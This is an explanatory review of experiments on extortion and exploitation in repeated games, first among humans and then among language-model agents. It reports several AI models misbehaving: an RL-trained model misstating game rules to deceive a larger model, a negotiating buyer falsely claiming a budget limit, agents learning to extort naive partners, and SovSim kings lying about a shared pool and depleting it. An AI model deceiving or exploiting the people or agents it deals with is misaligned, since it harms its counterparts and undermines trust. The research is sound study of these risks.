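Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had five small open-weight language models play against the four programs from the 2014 experiment. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds in each condition. The researchers measured how much more often a model cooperated with generous programs than with extortionate ones. In the 2014 experiment, people cooperated with the generous programs more often by about 34 percentage points.

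For the three reasoning models, the difference was 53 points for Qwen3-8B, 33 for a small DeepSeek model and 2 for Olmo-3-7B. For the two instruction-tuned models, which answer without reasoning at length first, it averaged −3 points. One of these, Llama-3.1-8B, tended to cooperate more with extortioners than with generous partners, and it cooperated as much or more after the other player betrayed it.

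The DeepSeek model's figure is almost the same as the human one, and the reasoning models' games against extortioners also tended to end near mutual defection. But the models' written reasoning suggests that they defect for a different reason than humans, who do it to punish. In the examples that Jung and colleagues print, Qwen considers a single round. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 4p + 1, so Qwen defects. The arithmetic is right for one round but ignores how Qwen's choice affects the opponent's future cooperation.

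The researchers then added a one-sentence reminder to the prompt that maximising the payoff in one round may not produce the highest total. Qwen's difference rose from 53 to 80 points. The model now cooperated steadily with generous programs, but its cooperation with extortioners still collapsed. The reminder had little effect on an instruction-tuned model.

A large difference isn't necessarily good play, though. A player that only wanted the highest total would cooperate fully with all four programs, so its difference would be zero. Jung and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned models' behaviour as passive compliance that leaves them open to exploitation, but compliance earns the most against a fixed extortioner. It is a weakness when the dominant agent would have lowered its demand after a refusal. The experiment can't measure how much a player loses by complying in that case, because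 the programs never changed their rules.

### Why extortion rarely lasts among equals

An extortioner does well against a cooperator but badly against another extortioner. If two players each insist on gaining three times as much as the other, relative to mutual defection, both demands can be met only if neither gains anything. In a population where players copy successful strategies, an extortioner's success makes extortion more common, so extortioners meet each other more often.

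In a population of unconditional cooperators and extortioners with χ = 3, an extortioner averages 3.73 against a cooperator and 1 against another extortioner. A cooperator averages 1.91 against an extortioner and 3 against another cooperator. Extortioners earn more than cooperators when they are rare, but once they make up four-ninths of the population, the two types earn the same and extortion stops spreading. Other strategies can then displace this mixture.

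In the 2012 simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, players imitated more successful members of their population and occasionally tried a new strategy. Extortioners were never the most common type in large populations, but they helped cooperation get started. Among players who always defect, an extortioner earns as much as anyone else and can spread by chance. Once it has spread, more cooperative strategies have something to gain and take over. Extortion survived only in populations of about ten or fewer, where outscoring one's neighbour matters more than scoring highly.

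The results were different when the two players came from separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes that live in them, so that extortioners never met each other. If the microbes adapted faster, they learned to cooperate with their hosts, and the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus. The slower side benefited because it didn't keep revising its strategy in response to the other. In effect, it was committed to its rule, like an extortioner who leaves a fixed strategy in place.

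Experiments with people of equal power also suggest that extortion needs some outside support. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), pairs of students played 49 rounds against each other. Without a bonus, nine players met the criteria for a generous strategy and the rest showed no sign of extortion. In other pairs, a player could win a €10 bonus by finishing at least 10% ahead of the partner, slightly more than the roughly €9 those players earned on average from the game itself.

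With the bonus available, some players adopted strategies that resembled extortion, and they did not become more cooperative when their partners resisted. But they earned less from the game than the generous players had earned without a bonus, so extortion paid only because of the extra €10. This gives companies that train or select agents a reason to be cautious about rewarding an agent for beating its counterpart if they want a high score.

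### The power to replace a partner

Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, gave one player an advantage over the others. They recruited 167 first-year biology students in Germany and divided them into two kinds of group. In 17 groups, one player faced two partners in separate prisoner's dilemmas, and the partners did not play each other. The payoffs were the usual ones at 10 cents a point, so mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents and mutual defection paid 10 cents. The players did not know that the game would last 60 rounds.

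The other 29 groups had a third partner, who began inactive. Inactive partners earned nothing. After every ten rounds, the dominant player could replace one of the two active partners with the inactive one. Nobody else could replace anyone or leave. All group members saw all decisions, so an inactive partner could see how the others were treated.

Dominant players used this power mainly against people who cooperated too little. When a partner had cooperated in half of their rounds or fewer, dominant players replaced them 51% of the time, compared with 17% for more cooperative partners. Cooperation by the active partners rose from 44% in the first 20 rounds to 64% in the last 20. Individual partners also became more cooperative over time, so the rise did not come only from replacing less cooperative people.

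The researchers called a dominant player an extortioner if the player cooperated at least 10% less than the partners did and the least cooperative partner earned less than the most cooperative one. The second condition meant that partners earned more by cooperating, even while being exploited. Thirteen of the 29 players who could replace partners met both conditions, compared with one of the 17 who could not.

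About three-quarters of dominant players rewarded their partners for cooperating, whether they could replace them (22 of 29) or not (13 of 17). But 15 of the 29 who could replace partners cooperated markedly less than their partners did, compared with only 3 of the 17 who could not. The power to replace partners allowed many of the players who rewarded cooperation to give less in return.

The 13 extortioners did considerably better than the 16 other players with the same power:

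| | Groups with an extortioner | Groups without one |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant player's cooperation | 37.1% | 51.9% |
| Partners' cooperation | 59.2% | 51.9% |
| Dominant player's payoff per interaction | 27.1 cents | 22.1 cents |
| Partners' payoff per interaction | 16.1 cents | 22.1 cents |

Extortion mostly moved money from the partners to the extortioners. The two sides together earned 43.2 cents per interaction in the extortionate groups and 44.2 cents in the rest. The extortioners gained 2.8 times as much as their partners over the 10 cents that mutual defection pays, close to the ratio for programs with χ = 3. They earned 5.5 cents more than an equal split would have given them, but still averaged less than the 30 cents that full mutual cooperation would have paid, because their partners did not always cooperate.

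These players did not follow Press and Dyson's rule exactly. They cooperated 20.5% of the time after a partner had defected, and they cooperated less towards the end of each ten-round block. The comparison in the table is also not controlled, because the players chose how to behave, and some may have become extortioners because their partners happened to be compliant. Only the power to replace a partner was randomly assigned, and its average effect was smaller. Dominant players earned 24.3 cents per interaction with that power and 20.7 cents without it.

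Partners earned about the same per interaction in both kinds of group (19.4 and 18.8 cents on average), but these averages leave out the rounds they spent on the sidelines. Three people shared two places, so each was active for 40 rounds on average, which implies total earnings of roughly €7.80 instead of about €11.30. The experiment's design guaranteed some of this loss, since one person always had to sit out. Partners who resisted lost the most. The least cooperative partner in a group earned €4.59 in total with an extortioner, compared with €7.53 with a dominant player who did not extort.

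Giving people the power to replace a partner made extortion common but not universal. Of the 29 dominant players, 16 did not extort at all, although most of the 29 said afterwards that they knew how strong their position was.

The power to replace a partner changes what that partner can get by refusing to cooperate. In the groups without replacement, a partner who always defects is guaranteed at least 10 cents a round, and the dominant player also loses from the lack of cooperation. In the groups with it, the dominant player can bring in someone else and send that partner to the sidelines, where the guaranteed minimum falls to zero. Refusal no longer works as a veto, and the partner who refuses bears most of the loss.

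Hilbe and colleagues derive the wider range of possible results from the folk theorem, a standard result about games repeated indefinitely. Under this theorem, patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each gets more than the minimum they can guarantee themselves. When that minimum is zero, there is an equilibrium in which the dominant player defects in almost every round while both active partners always cooperate. Equal payoffs are also possible, so the theorem doesn't determine which result a group will reach. A partner who could leave for another group would have a higher minimum and less reason to accept unequal terms.

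Unequal positions may not be enough for extortion if the weaker side can't see what it is agreeing to. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) used a trust game in which only the second player could profit from betraying a cooperative partner. The first player did best by cooperating if the second player's chance of cooperating was above one quarter. Players kept their roles but met a new partner in every round. Some first players saw how often their current partner had cooperated in all earlier rounds, while others saw only the partner's last action.

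When the first player could see the second player's full cooperation rate, 34% of second players earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. In a version where players submitted a strategy in advance, 59% did, and the most popular choice was to cooperate 75% of the time. When only the last action was visible, no second player did so in either version. A first player who sees a single defection can't tell whether the partner cooperates three-quarters of the time or has stopped cooperating, and so can't accept the first kind of partner while punishing the second.

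## Agents that learn to exploit their partners

Press and Dyson worked out their extortion strategies with algebra, but an AI agent can find similar ones by trial and error. It needs only a reward for its own payoff and a partner that adapts to it, not an instruction to exploit anyone.

An ordinary reinforcement learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Two such naive learners usually end up always defecting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A learning-aware agent takes into account how its current moves affect what its partner later learns to do. Researchers call it opponent shaping when an agent deliberately uses this influence.

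### How an agent learns to shape its partner

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, developed a training method for such agents that does not require access to the partner's internal parameters or learning rule. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 1 each and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Training has four steps:

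1. The learning-aware agent plays 16 ten-round games in parallel against a naive learner.
2. The naive learner uses all 16 games to update its strategy and raise its own payoff.
3. The two repeat this until they have played 20 batches. The learning-aware agent remembers the earlier batches, while the naive learner sees only the current game.
4. The learning-aware agent then updates its own strategy to raise its total payoff over all 20 batches.

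The difficulty lies in deciding which early moves deserve credit for later payoffs. Because the naive learner learns from 16 games at once, a move in one game affects all 16 games in the next batch. The method therefore credits each move with

(1/16) × (the agent's remaining payoff in that game) + (its average payoff per game in all later batches).

Without the factor of 1/16, the immediate payoff far outweighs the move's effect on the partner. An earlier method lacked this factor, and its agents defected from the start and earned less.

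The new agents extorted naive learners. They defected little in the early batches, while the partner was learning to cooperate, and took advantage of its cooperation later. In a simplified version of the game, even agents that began by always defecting learned this strategy. An agent that always defects gives its partner no reason to cooperate. If it sometimes cooperates after a round in which only the partner cooperated, the partner learns to cooperate more often, which gives the agent more chances to profit by defecting.

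Meulemans and colleagues trained agents in the simplified game from 64 random starting points and fitted Press and Dyson's extortion formula to each resulting strategy. The formula fitted these strategies well but fitted 64 random strategies poorly. They did not expect an exact match, because their agents maximised payoffs over the partner's whole learning period. A close fit does not show how unequal the payoffs were, since the same family of strategies includes tit-for-tat, which gives both players equal long-run payoffs.

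### Why two extortioners can end up cooperating

Two extortioners with fixed strategies earn no more than they would from mutual defection, but two that keep learning can earn more. When Meulemans and colleagues trained a pair of extortionate agents against each other, both learned to cooperate because each agent's strategy made cooperation more profitable for the other than defection.

This worked only because the agents had first met naive learners. Learning-aware agents that trained only with each other kept defecting, because none of them could watch a partner learn and discover that rewarding cooperation was in their interest. In a mixed group, meeting naive learners gave the agents a reason to stop always defecting, and they had reason to stop extorting each other once they also met other learning-aware agents. They ended up cooperating with each other but still extorting naive learners,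 although nobody told them which kind of partner they faced. So cooperation between two capable agents is poor evidence of how either would treat a weaker one.

An exploited agent can still earn more than it would with some other partners. Meulemans and colleagues also used a game in which two players pick apples beside a river. Apples grow only if someone cleans the river, cleaning earns nothing, and each player can temporarily freeze the other. The learning-aware agents got their naive partners to do more of the cleaning. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by rival methods, because the river was cleaner and the players froze each other less.

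A partner can be exploited even when its internal parameters stay fixed. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained small neural networks against a wide range of random strategies. The networks learned to work out an opponent's strategy during a single 100-round game and switch to the best reply. The researchers then froze the parameters of one of these networks and trained another against it, and the second network learned to extort the first. As in the 2024 work, two extortioners that trained together became cooperative.

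Language models also adapt to what happens within a conversation, so a deployed model could be vulnerable to extortion even if its developer never retrains it. The extent of this vulnerability is uncertain because the networks were tiny and specialised in one game. The reasoning models that Jung and colleagues tested mostly stopped cooperating with extortioners, which left the extortioners little to gain.

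Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested opponent shaping on a language model, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Two copies that learned naively ended in mutual defection. The researchers then gave one copy a running count of past outcomes and let it update only after its partner had updated five times. This copy learned to steer its partner into exploitable play in the prisoner's dilemma and two other competitive games. In games where the players' interests were closer, the same method improved their joint results.

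### Trust-and-Split

These experiments aimed to produce agents that influence their partners. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) examined ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards each model only for its own score. Language models start out more cooperative than untrained networks, so they might have avoided falling into mutual defection.

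One of the games, Trust-and-Split, was new. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand but 1 point to the other. The players send one message each, then simultaneously state how many coins they want. If the claims add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their claims. Both players then see both hands and both claims, so each can tell whether the other lied.

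The best joint policy is for both players to report their hands honestly and give all ten coins to the player with the winning hand. Together they then earn 100 points a round, and since each has the winning hand half the time, each averages 50. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

Piche and colleagues trained several Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by having each play against itself. All became greedy in Trust-and-Split, the prisoner's dilemma and a game about splitting hats, books and balls. In Trust-and-Split they still reported their hands honestly but claimed all the coins. Honesty did not put them at a disadvantage, because neither player's claim depended on what the other had said.

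Deception appeared when the partner could not learn. Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to win at the larger one's expense. In some games it misstated the rules of rock, paper, scissors. When it held scissors against rock, it would say that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In the published example, it worked through the arithmetic of the split in its written reasoning but did not consider that the other player might be lying.

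The small model was rewarded only for points, so it found this tactic without any instruction to deceive. But the researchers had set GPT-OSS-120B to low reasoning effort, and a model that reasoned longer might have noticed the false claim. They found similar exploitation of GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, but in only one training run.

### Training an agent to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that Juan Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. In reinforcement learning, a move's advantage is how much better the agent does after making it than in comparable games. Ordinary training strengthens moves with a positive advantage. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage A₁ with

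A₁ + βγ × A₂ × S,

where A₂ is the partner's advantage at that point and S is a sum of the agent's own advantages earlier in the game, with recent ones counting for more. β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ discounts over time.

Suppose βγ is 1 and a generous move takes 1 point from the agent and gives the partner 1 point. If the game has gone well for the agent so far, with S = 2, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, and training makes the move more likely. If the game has gone badly, with S = −2, the total is −1 − 2 = −3, and training makes the move less likely. The agent learns to be generous after good treatment but not after bad treatment, much like tit-for-tat.

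The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B this way with eight seeds. For comparison, they trained greedy agents on their own scores and cooperators on the pair's combined score. The table gives the average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
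| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A greedy agent finished 33 points ahead of a cooperator but less than 4 ahead of an Advantage Alignment agent. A new model trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned it the highest score. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat was a poor substitute for Advantage Alignment, since it worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games.

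The Advantage Alignment agents were hard to exploit, but they also exploited others. They earned more than the cooperators they faced, and the gap was wider in the game with hats, books and balls, where they scored 134 points to the cooperators' 103. Full mutual cooperation would have given each player about 128, so the agents gained about 6 points by deviating and the cooperators lost about 25.

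The method is also unreliable. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, which competing companies would probably not share.

### A buyer trained on profit

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer agent to haggle over products listed on Amazon. The buyer was Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, and the seller was a fixed copy of the same model. Each knew its own limit but not the other's. For a budget B, a seller's cost C and a final price P, the buyer's reward was

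R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

When the budget exceeds the cost, R is the buyer's share of the surplus. When it doesn't, any deal the seller can accept gives the buyer a negative reward. Walking away earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1.

In one test, the product was a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24, and the buyer had a budget of $56. Before training, the buyer opened at $50 and soon paid the full $56, for a reward of 0. After training, it opened at $10 and bought the bottle for $30, which earned a reward of 0.79. An even split of the surplus would have meant a price of $39.62. The trained buyer also falsely told the seller that it could go no higher than $30.

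The buyer's behaviour went through four phases during 60 rounds of training:

- Up to round 12, it learned to open with much lower offers, and its profits rose.
- From round 12 to round 20, its offers were so low that sellers often refused to deal.
- From round 20 to round 30, it raised its opening offers a little and reached more agreements.
- From round 30 on, it lowered its opening offers again but kept sellers talking for longer, and about 90% of possible deals still went through.

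On 128 products that it had not seen in training, the buyer did far better than much larger models facing the same seller.

| Buyer | Share of surplus in completed deals | Rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B after training | 84% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 44% | 92% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (1 trillion parameters) | 37% | 91% |
| Qwen3-30B before training | 24% | 73% |

Some of this lead came from practice against that particular seller. When GPT-5.4 took over as the seller, the trained buyer's average reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41, still more than double the 0.18 that GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer. The trained buyer gained more for itself partly by risking deals that would have benefited both sides. It reached agreement in only 75% of negotiations, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4. Even when the original seller had instructions to beg desperately for a better price, the trained buyer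 took 70% of the surplus, compared with 42% for GPT-5.4.

This is a weaker example of unrequested exploitation than the false claims in Trust-and-Split, because the prompt told the buyer to spend as little as possible and included a sample reply in which the buyer pleaded a tight budget. But the buyer made little use of the same prompt before training, so it evidently learned from the reward how to apply the pressure.

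### Models without training for the game

Some general-purpose models exploit generous partners without any such training. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments, mostly alongside ten classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. They prompted the models to maximise their total score. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored above average could gain copies in the next phase, replacing weaker ones. They also varied the chance that a match would end after each round.

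The models differed most when that chance was 75%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2% of its moves and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in 96%. GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase, while Gemini grew from two to 16 of the 24 players. No strategy in the tournaments was designed to cooperate unconditionally, but GPT-4o mini nearly did here.

Gemini's play in this tournament is poor evidence that it prefers to exploit its partners, since it defected against everyone. Each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, so it lasted 1.33 rounds on average. Against a tit-for-tat player, always cooperating would then earn an average of 4 points and always defecting 5.33, so Gemini was following its instructions when it defected. When the chance of ending was 10%, it cooperated in 85% of its moves.

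Better evidence comes from a tournament that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran with three language models, a program that inferred its opponents' strategies and a random player. After defecting against a partner that had cooperated, Gemini cooperated in the next round 16% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-4o mini and 65% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, so Gemini was the most inclined of the three to keep taking advantage. After a partner had defected against them, Gemini cooperated 9% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Claude 63%, so Claude was the easiest to exploit repeatedly. Even so, Claude had five players left at the end and GPT-4o mini had three. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and all of these models are now old.

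### Unequal rules and unequal foresight

In the prisoner's dilemma, the river game and Trust-and-Split, both players have the same moves and the same chances. The agents that did better had better foresight, more practice or less patience with a generous partner. The rules gave no agent the extra control that a king or a sole supplier has.

The bargaining game is a partial exception. In each of its six turns, the buyer sends a message and then the seller replies, and talks that run past the sixth turn fail. The buyer therefore makes the last offer that the seller can accept, which turns the end of the negotiation into an ultimatum game with the buyer as proposer. This advantage can't explain why the trained buyer beat other buyers, who all had it too, but it may have raised the share that any skilled buyer could take.

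Training often favoured one agent more than the game itself did. GPT-OSS-120B and the seller could not learn from one game to the next, while their opponents practised against them many times. The naive learners did update, but only in response to a partner whose strategy stayed fixed until they had finished. When Piche and colleagues let two equal models learn at the same pace, neither gained a lasting advantage, and both ended up with the poor payoffs that result from mutual greed. A company that deploys a fixed model among agents that are still learning puts it in much the same position as GPT-OSS-120B.

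## A shared resource with a boss or a king

A king who shares a fishery with three peasants can take whatever they leave, so the king does not need to learn or bargain better than they do. Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, put people in this position in a laboratory. Borah adapted their game for language models in a simulation called SovSim. The main change is that the models play up to 12 rounds instead of one, with a stock that carries over between rounds.

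### The rules

SovSim's $120 pool doubles between rounds, up to that limit, and collapses if less than $12 remains. Agents extract in steps of $3, and each earns

payoff = (own extraction)/3 + (what remains in the pool)/4.

The simulation has four versions:

- **Equals.** Four citizens choose at the same time and may take up to $30 each.
- **Boss.** Three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and then chooses, also up to $30.
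- **King.** Three peasants choose first, up to $30 each. The king sees what they took and may then take everything that remains.
- **King who may lie.** The king first sees the true size of the pool and announces a figure to the peasants, who see only that figure. Play then continues as in the king version.

Cox and his co-authors designed the first three. Borah added the lying king and the regrowth, and took the 12-round limit from GovSim, an earlier simulation in which equal agents share a stock. All four agents in a SovSim society run on the same model and cannot talk to one another, punish anyone or form a coalition.

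### What restraint is worth to a king

If each peasant takes $15, a king who takes z dollars of the remaining $75 earns

z/3 + (75 − z)/4 = 18.75 + z/12,

so each further dollar is worth only about 8 cents to the king. Taking $15 earns $20 and leaves $60, which doubles back to a full pool. Taking all $75 earns $25 and ends the game. In the final round there is no future to protect, so the king's best plan against these peasants is to take $15 for 11 rounds and everything in the twelfth.

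| King's plan, if each peasant always takes $15 | King's total | Each peasant's total | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take everything in round 1 | $25 | $5 | $40 |
| Take $15 for 11 rounds, then everything | $245 | $225 | $920 |
| Take $15 in all 12 rounds | $240 | $240 | $960 |

Even with two rounds left, a king earns $20 + $25 = $45 by waiting, against $25 by seizing the pool immediately. With such peasants, seizing it early would make sense only if the king thought the next round had less than a one-in-five chance of happening.

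Seizing power early is therefore shortsighted. It is also exploitation if the benchmark is an equal split of the round's earnings, since the king gets $25 of the $40 and an equal share would be $10. It looks less like exploitation if the benchmark is a whole game among equals, because the king also ends up far poorer than it would have been as a citizen.

Peasants can exploit a king who does plan ahead. If each peasant takes $18, only $66 remains, and the king must take only $6 to keep the pool full. The king then earns $17 in that round and each peasant earns $21. The king should still accept this, because taking the $66 would earn it $22 once and nothing afterwards. Because the king moves last, it can destroy the pool, but it also must give up income to save it. This puts the peasants in much the same position as the proposer in an ultimatum game.

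How much a peasant should take depends on what it expects the king to do. If the king's take is fixed, extracting another $3 gains the peasant only 25 cents. If the king is going to empty the pool, there is no remainder to lose, and the peasant gains every dollar it extracts. A peasant who expects the king to empty the pool should take $30.

### How long the pool lasted

Borah ran each of 11 models five times in each version. The table shows the average number of rounds played, including the round when the pool collapsed, and the average share of the remainder that the king took in the ordinary king version.

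| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie | King's share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8.0 | 30% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 12 | 12 | 12 | 3.0 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | 12 | 11.4 | 11.6 | 26% |
| o3 | 12 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 12 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Grok-4.1 | 12 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 48% |
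| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 96% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 12 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |

Ten of the 11 models reached the last round in every run when the agents were equals, but only GPT-4o and Gemini did when one agent was king. As king, Mistral, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini each ended the game in round 1 every time.

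As equals, groups of Llama, Grok or Gemini agents earned $920 in every run, the amount four agents get by taking $15 each for 11 rounds and emptying the pool in the twelfth. With a Mistral or Gemma king, the group earned only $40, the least four agents can earn in a single round.

As equals, GPT-4o groups earned $1,052, more than any of these, because they took less. But they score 0.81 on Borah's efficiency measure, while the Llama groups score a perfect 1.00, because the measure rises with extraction up to $60 a round. Extraction destroys money in this game, so the payoff is the better guide.

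Borah also pooled the 120 runs of the six models in the main study and allowed for differences between models. On average, games lasted 3.2 fewer rounds with a boss than among equals, 6.9 fewer with a king and 7.6 fewer with a king who may lie. The drops from equals to a boss and from a boss to a king are statistically solid, but the difference between the two kinds of king is not.

Five runs are thin evidence about any single model, especially because Borah set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to zero. Several models then gave identical results in all five runs, so the repetitions added little. At three higher temperatures, the GPT-4o-mini society still collapsed almost at once, and the GPT-4o society collapsed in one run in five at two of the settings. All 11 models have since been superseded, and none came from Anthropic. The newer models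 in the set were not always safer. GPT-5 societies lasted 3.8 rounds under a king, while societies of the older GPT-4o lasted all 12.

Across the 11 models, the pool collapsed sooner when the dominant agent took a larger share. The correlation is −0.86, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Borah concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the resource. Some of this correlation is built into the game, since a king who takes everything ends the game by definition.

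The king's average share can also be a poor guide to who depleted the pool. In one Llama game, the king took $60 of the $75 left in round 1, or 80%. The remaining $15 doubled to $30, and the three peasants then took $9 each, which left $3 and depleted the pool. The king took nothing in round 2, so its average share over the game was only 40%. In the o4-mini societies, peasants took about $27 each in the first round and left the king $39, so the pool would have shrunk even if the king had taken nothing.

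### When the dominant agent comes out ahead

A pool that lasts 12 rounds may still benefit one agent at the others' expense. Borah reports each group's total payoff and an index of how equally its members shared it. If the three subordinate agents earned about the same, we can use these two numbers to estimate what the agent in charge and the subordinates each earned.

| Society | Dominant agent | Each subordinate agent | Each agent in the game among equals |
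|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with a boss | $294 | $216 | $231 |
| GPT-4o with a king | $276 | $225 | $263 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a king | $25 | $6 | $258 |

The GPT-4o-mini king took the largest share and earned about 90% less than it would have as a citizen. The GPT-5 boss did far better, taking about $30 in every round while its workers took about $9 each. The total of $57 was just under the $60 that the pool can replace. Compared with the equal-powers benchmark, the boss earned about $63 more and each worker about $15 less. By that benchmark the boss exploited its workers, and nothing in the game stopped it.

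DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemini bosses behaved similarly. They took more than a quarter of the sustainable harvest in 85–98% of rounds, while their workers did so in only 7–12%. The pool lasted to the end in every run, so all of these runs would count as successes if judged only by survival.

An o3 worker's written reasoning shows how such an arrangement can arise. The worker expected the boss to take the full $30, calculated that the three workers could afford to take about $30 between them, and took $9. The workers' restraint left room for the boss to take more, but the o3 boss in the published example also took $9, reasoning that taking more would look exploitative and might provoke the workers later.

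GPT-5's subordinate agents took more than an equal share of the sustainable harvest in 64% of their decisions under a king, compared with 8% under a boss. The pool collapsed in about four rounds under the king.

In the Gemini societies, by contrast, the peasants took more than an equal share in every round, while the king did so in only one of 12. Since all four agents get the same share of the remainder, each peasant must have earned more than the king. Borah credits the king's restraint, which is fair, but this is also the situation worked out above, in which the peasants commit first and a patient king compensates by taking less.

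These arrangements rely on four copies of one model having the same idea of who should give way. A GPT-5 boss might gain much less with o4-mini workers, which tend to take as much as they can. SovSim's experiments have not mixed models, so they don't test this.

### Lying about the size of the pool

Across the six models in the main study, kings who could lie about the pool announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. GPT-4o did so in all 40 of its rounds and o3 in 39 of 43. Only o4-mini was often truthful, announcing the true figure in three of its six rounds.

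The prompt comes close to suggesting this behaviour, since the king is told that the announced value need not match the true one and is asked to explain its "strategy" for the announcement. The 94% rate therefore shows that models readily lie when lying is permitted, but it is weak evidence that they would lie unprompted.

Most kings understated the pool, which gives peasants a reason to take less and leaves more for the king. The average gap was $17 for GPT-4o, $31 for GPT-5 and $44 for o3. When an o4-mini king lied, it declared a full $120 pool to be empty. GPT-4o-mini overstated the pool. In the published example, it announced $150, although the rules the peasants had read cap the pool at $120.

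A king can lie about the size of the pool to exploit its peasants or to protect the pool from them. One GPT-4o king announced $100 when the pool held $120, then took $60 of the $93 that its peasants left. An o3 king also misled its peasants, announcing $80, but it took nothing, reasoning that a preserved resource was worth more than a quick gain.

Being able to detect the king's lie did not protect the subordinate agents either. In a separate test, Borah gave models the previous stock and everyone's extractions and asked whether the king's figure was accurate. o4-mini was right every time, GPT-4o-mini 6% of the time, and Llama 4%. The o4-mini societies still lasted only 1.2 rounds on average. A peasant that spots a false figure in SovSim cannot expose or punish the king. It can only take more, which hastens the collapse.

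Letting the king lie affected how payoffs were divided more than how long the pool lasted. In the six-model comparison, the average share of the remainder that kings took rose from 56% to about 65%, and payoffs became less equal. Both changes are statistically significant, but the changes in survival and total payoff are not. The Gemini societies, however, survived every run under an ordinary king and collapsed in round 3 of every run when the king could lie.

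The option to lie may also change how a king reasons about its role. Two people read samples of the models' reasoning and labelled each one as concerned with joint welfare or only with the agent's own payoff. The share concerned with joint welfare fell from 90% in the ordinary version to 50% in the lying version for GPT-4o kings, and from 25% to zero for GPT-5 kings. There were only ten samples for each model, role and version, so only differences as large as GPT-4o's are informative.

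*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) includes a related form of control in its simulation, AgentElect. The agents elect a leader, who alone sees what each agent harvested and how much stock remains, and who writes the harvest report for the others. The leader is free to falsify the report to make its leadership look good or to hide its own overuse. Because the stock grows by a random factor between 1 and 3 each cycle, instead of always doubling as in SovSim, an agent could not prove the report false by arithmetic even if it knew last cycle's stock and every harvest.

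### Why models that know better still empty the pool

The collapses do not seem to happen because the models cannot do the arithmetic. Borah tested this with sets of 50 questions, and all six models were almost perfect at calculating how the pool regrows. When choosing between immediate maximum extraction and a sustainable strategy that yields more over many rounds, they were correct 92–96% of the time. GPT-4o-mini scored 100% on choosing a sustainable amount, yet the pool collapsed in the first round when it was king.

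One of those kings had $78 available. It listed the payoffs for the current round, took $72 for a payoff of $25.50, and explained that this left $6 to regenerate. Its arithmetic was right but covered only one round of a 12-round game.

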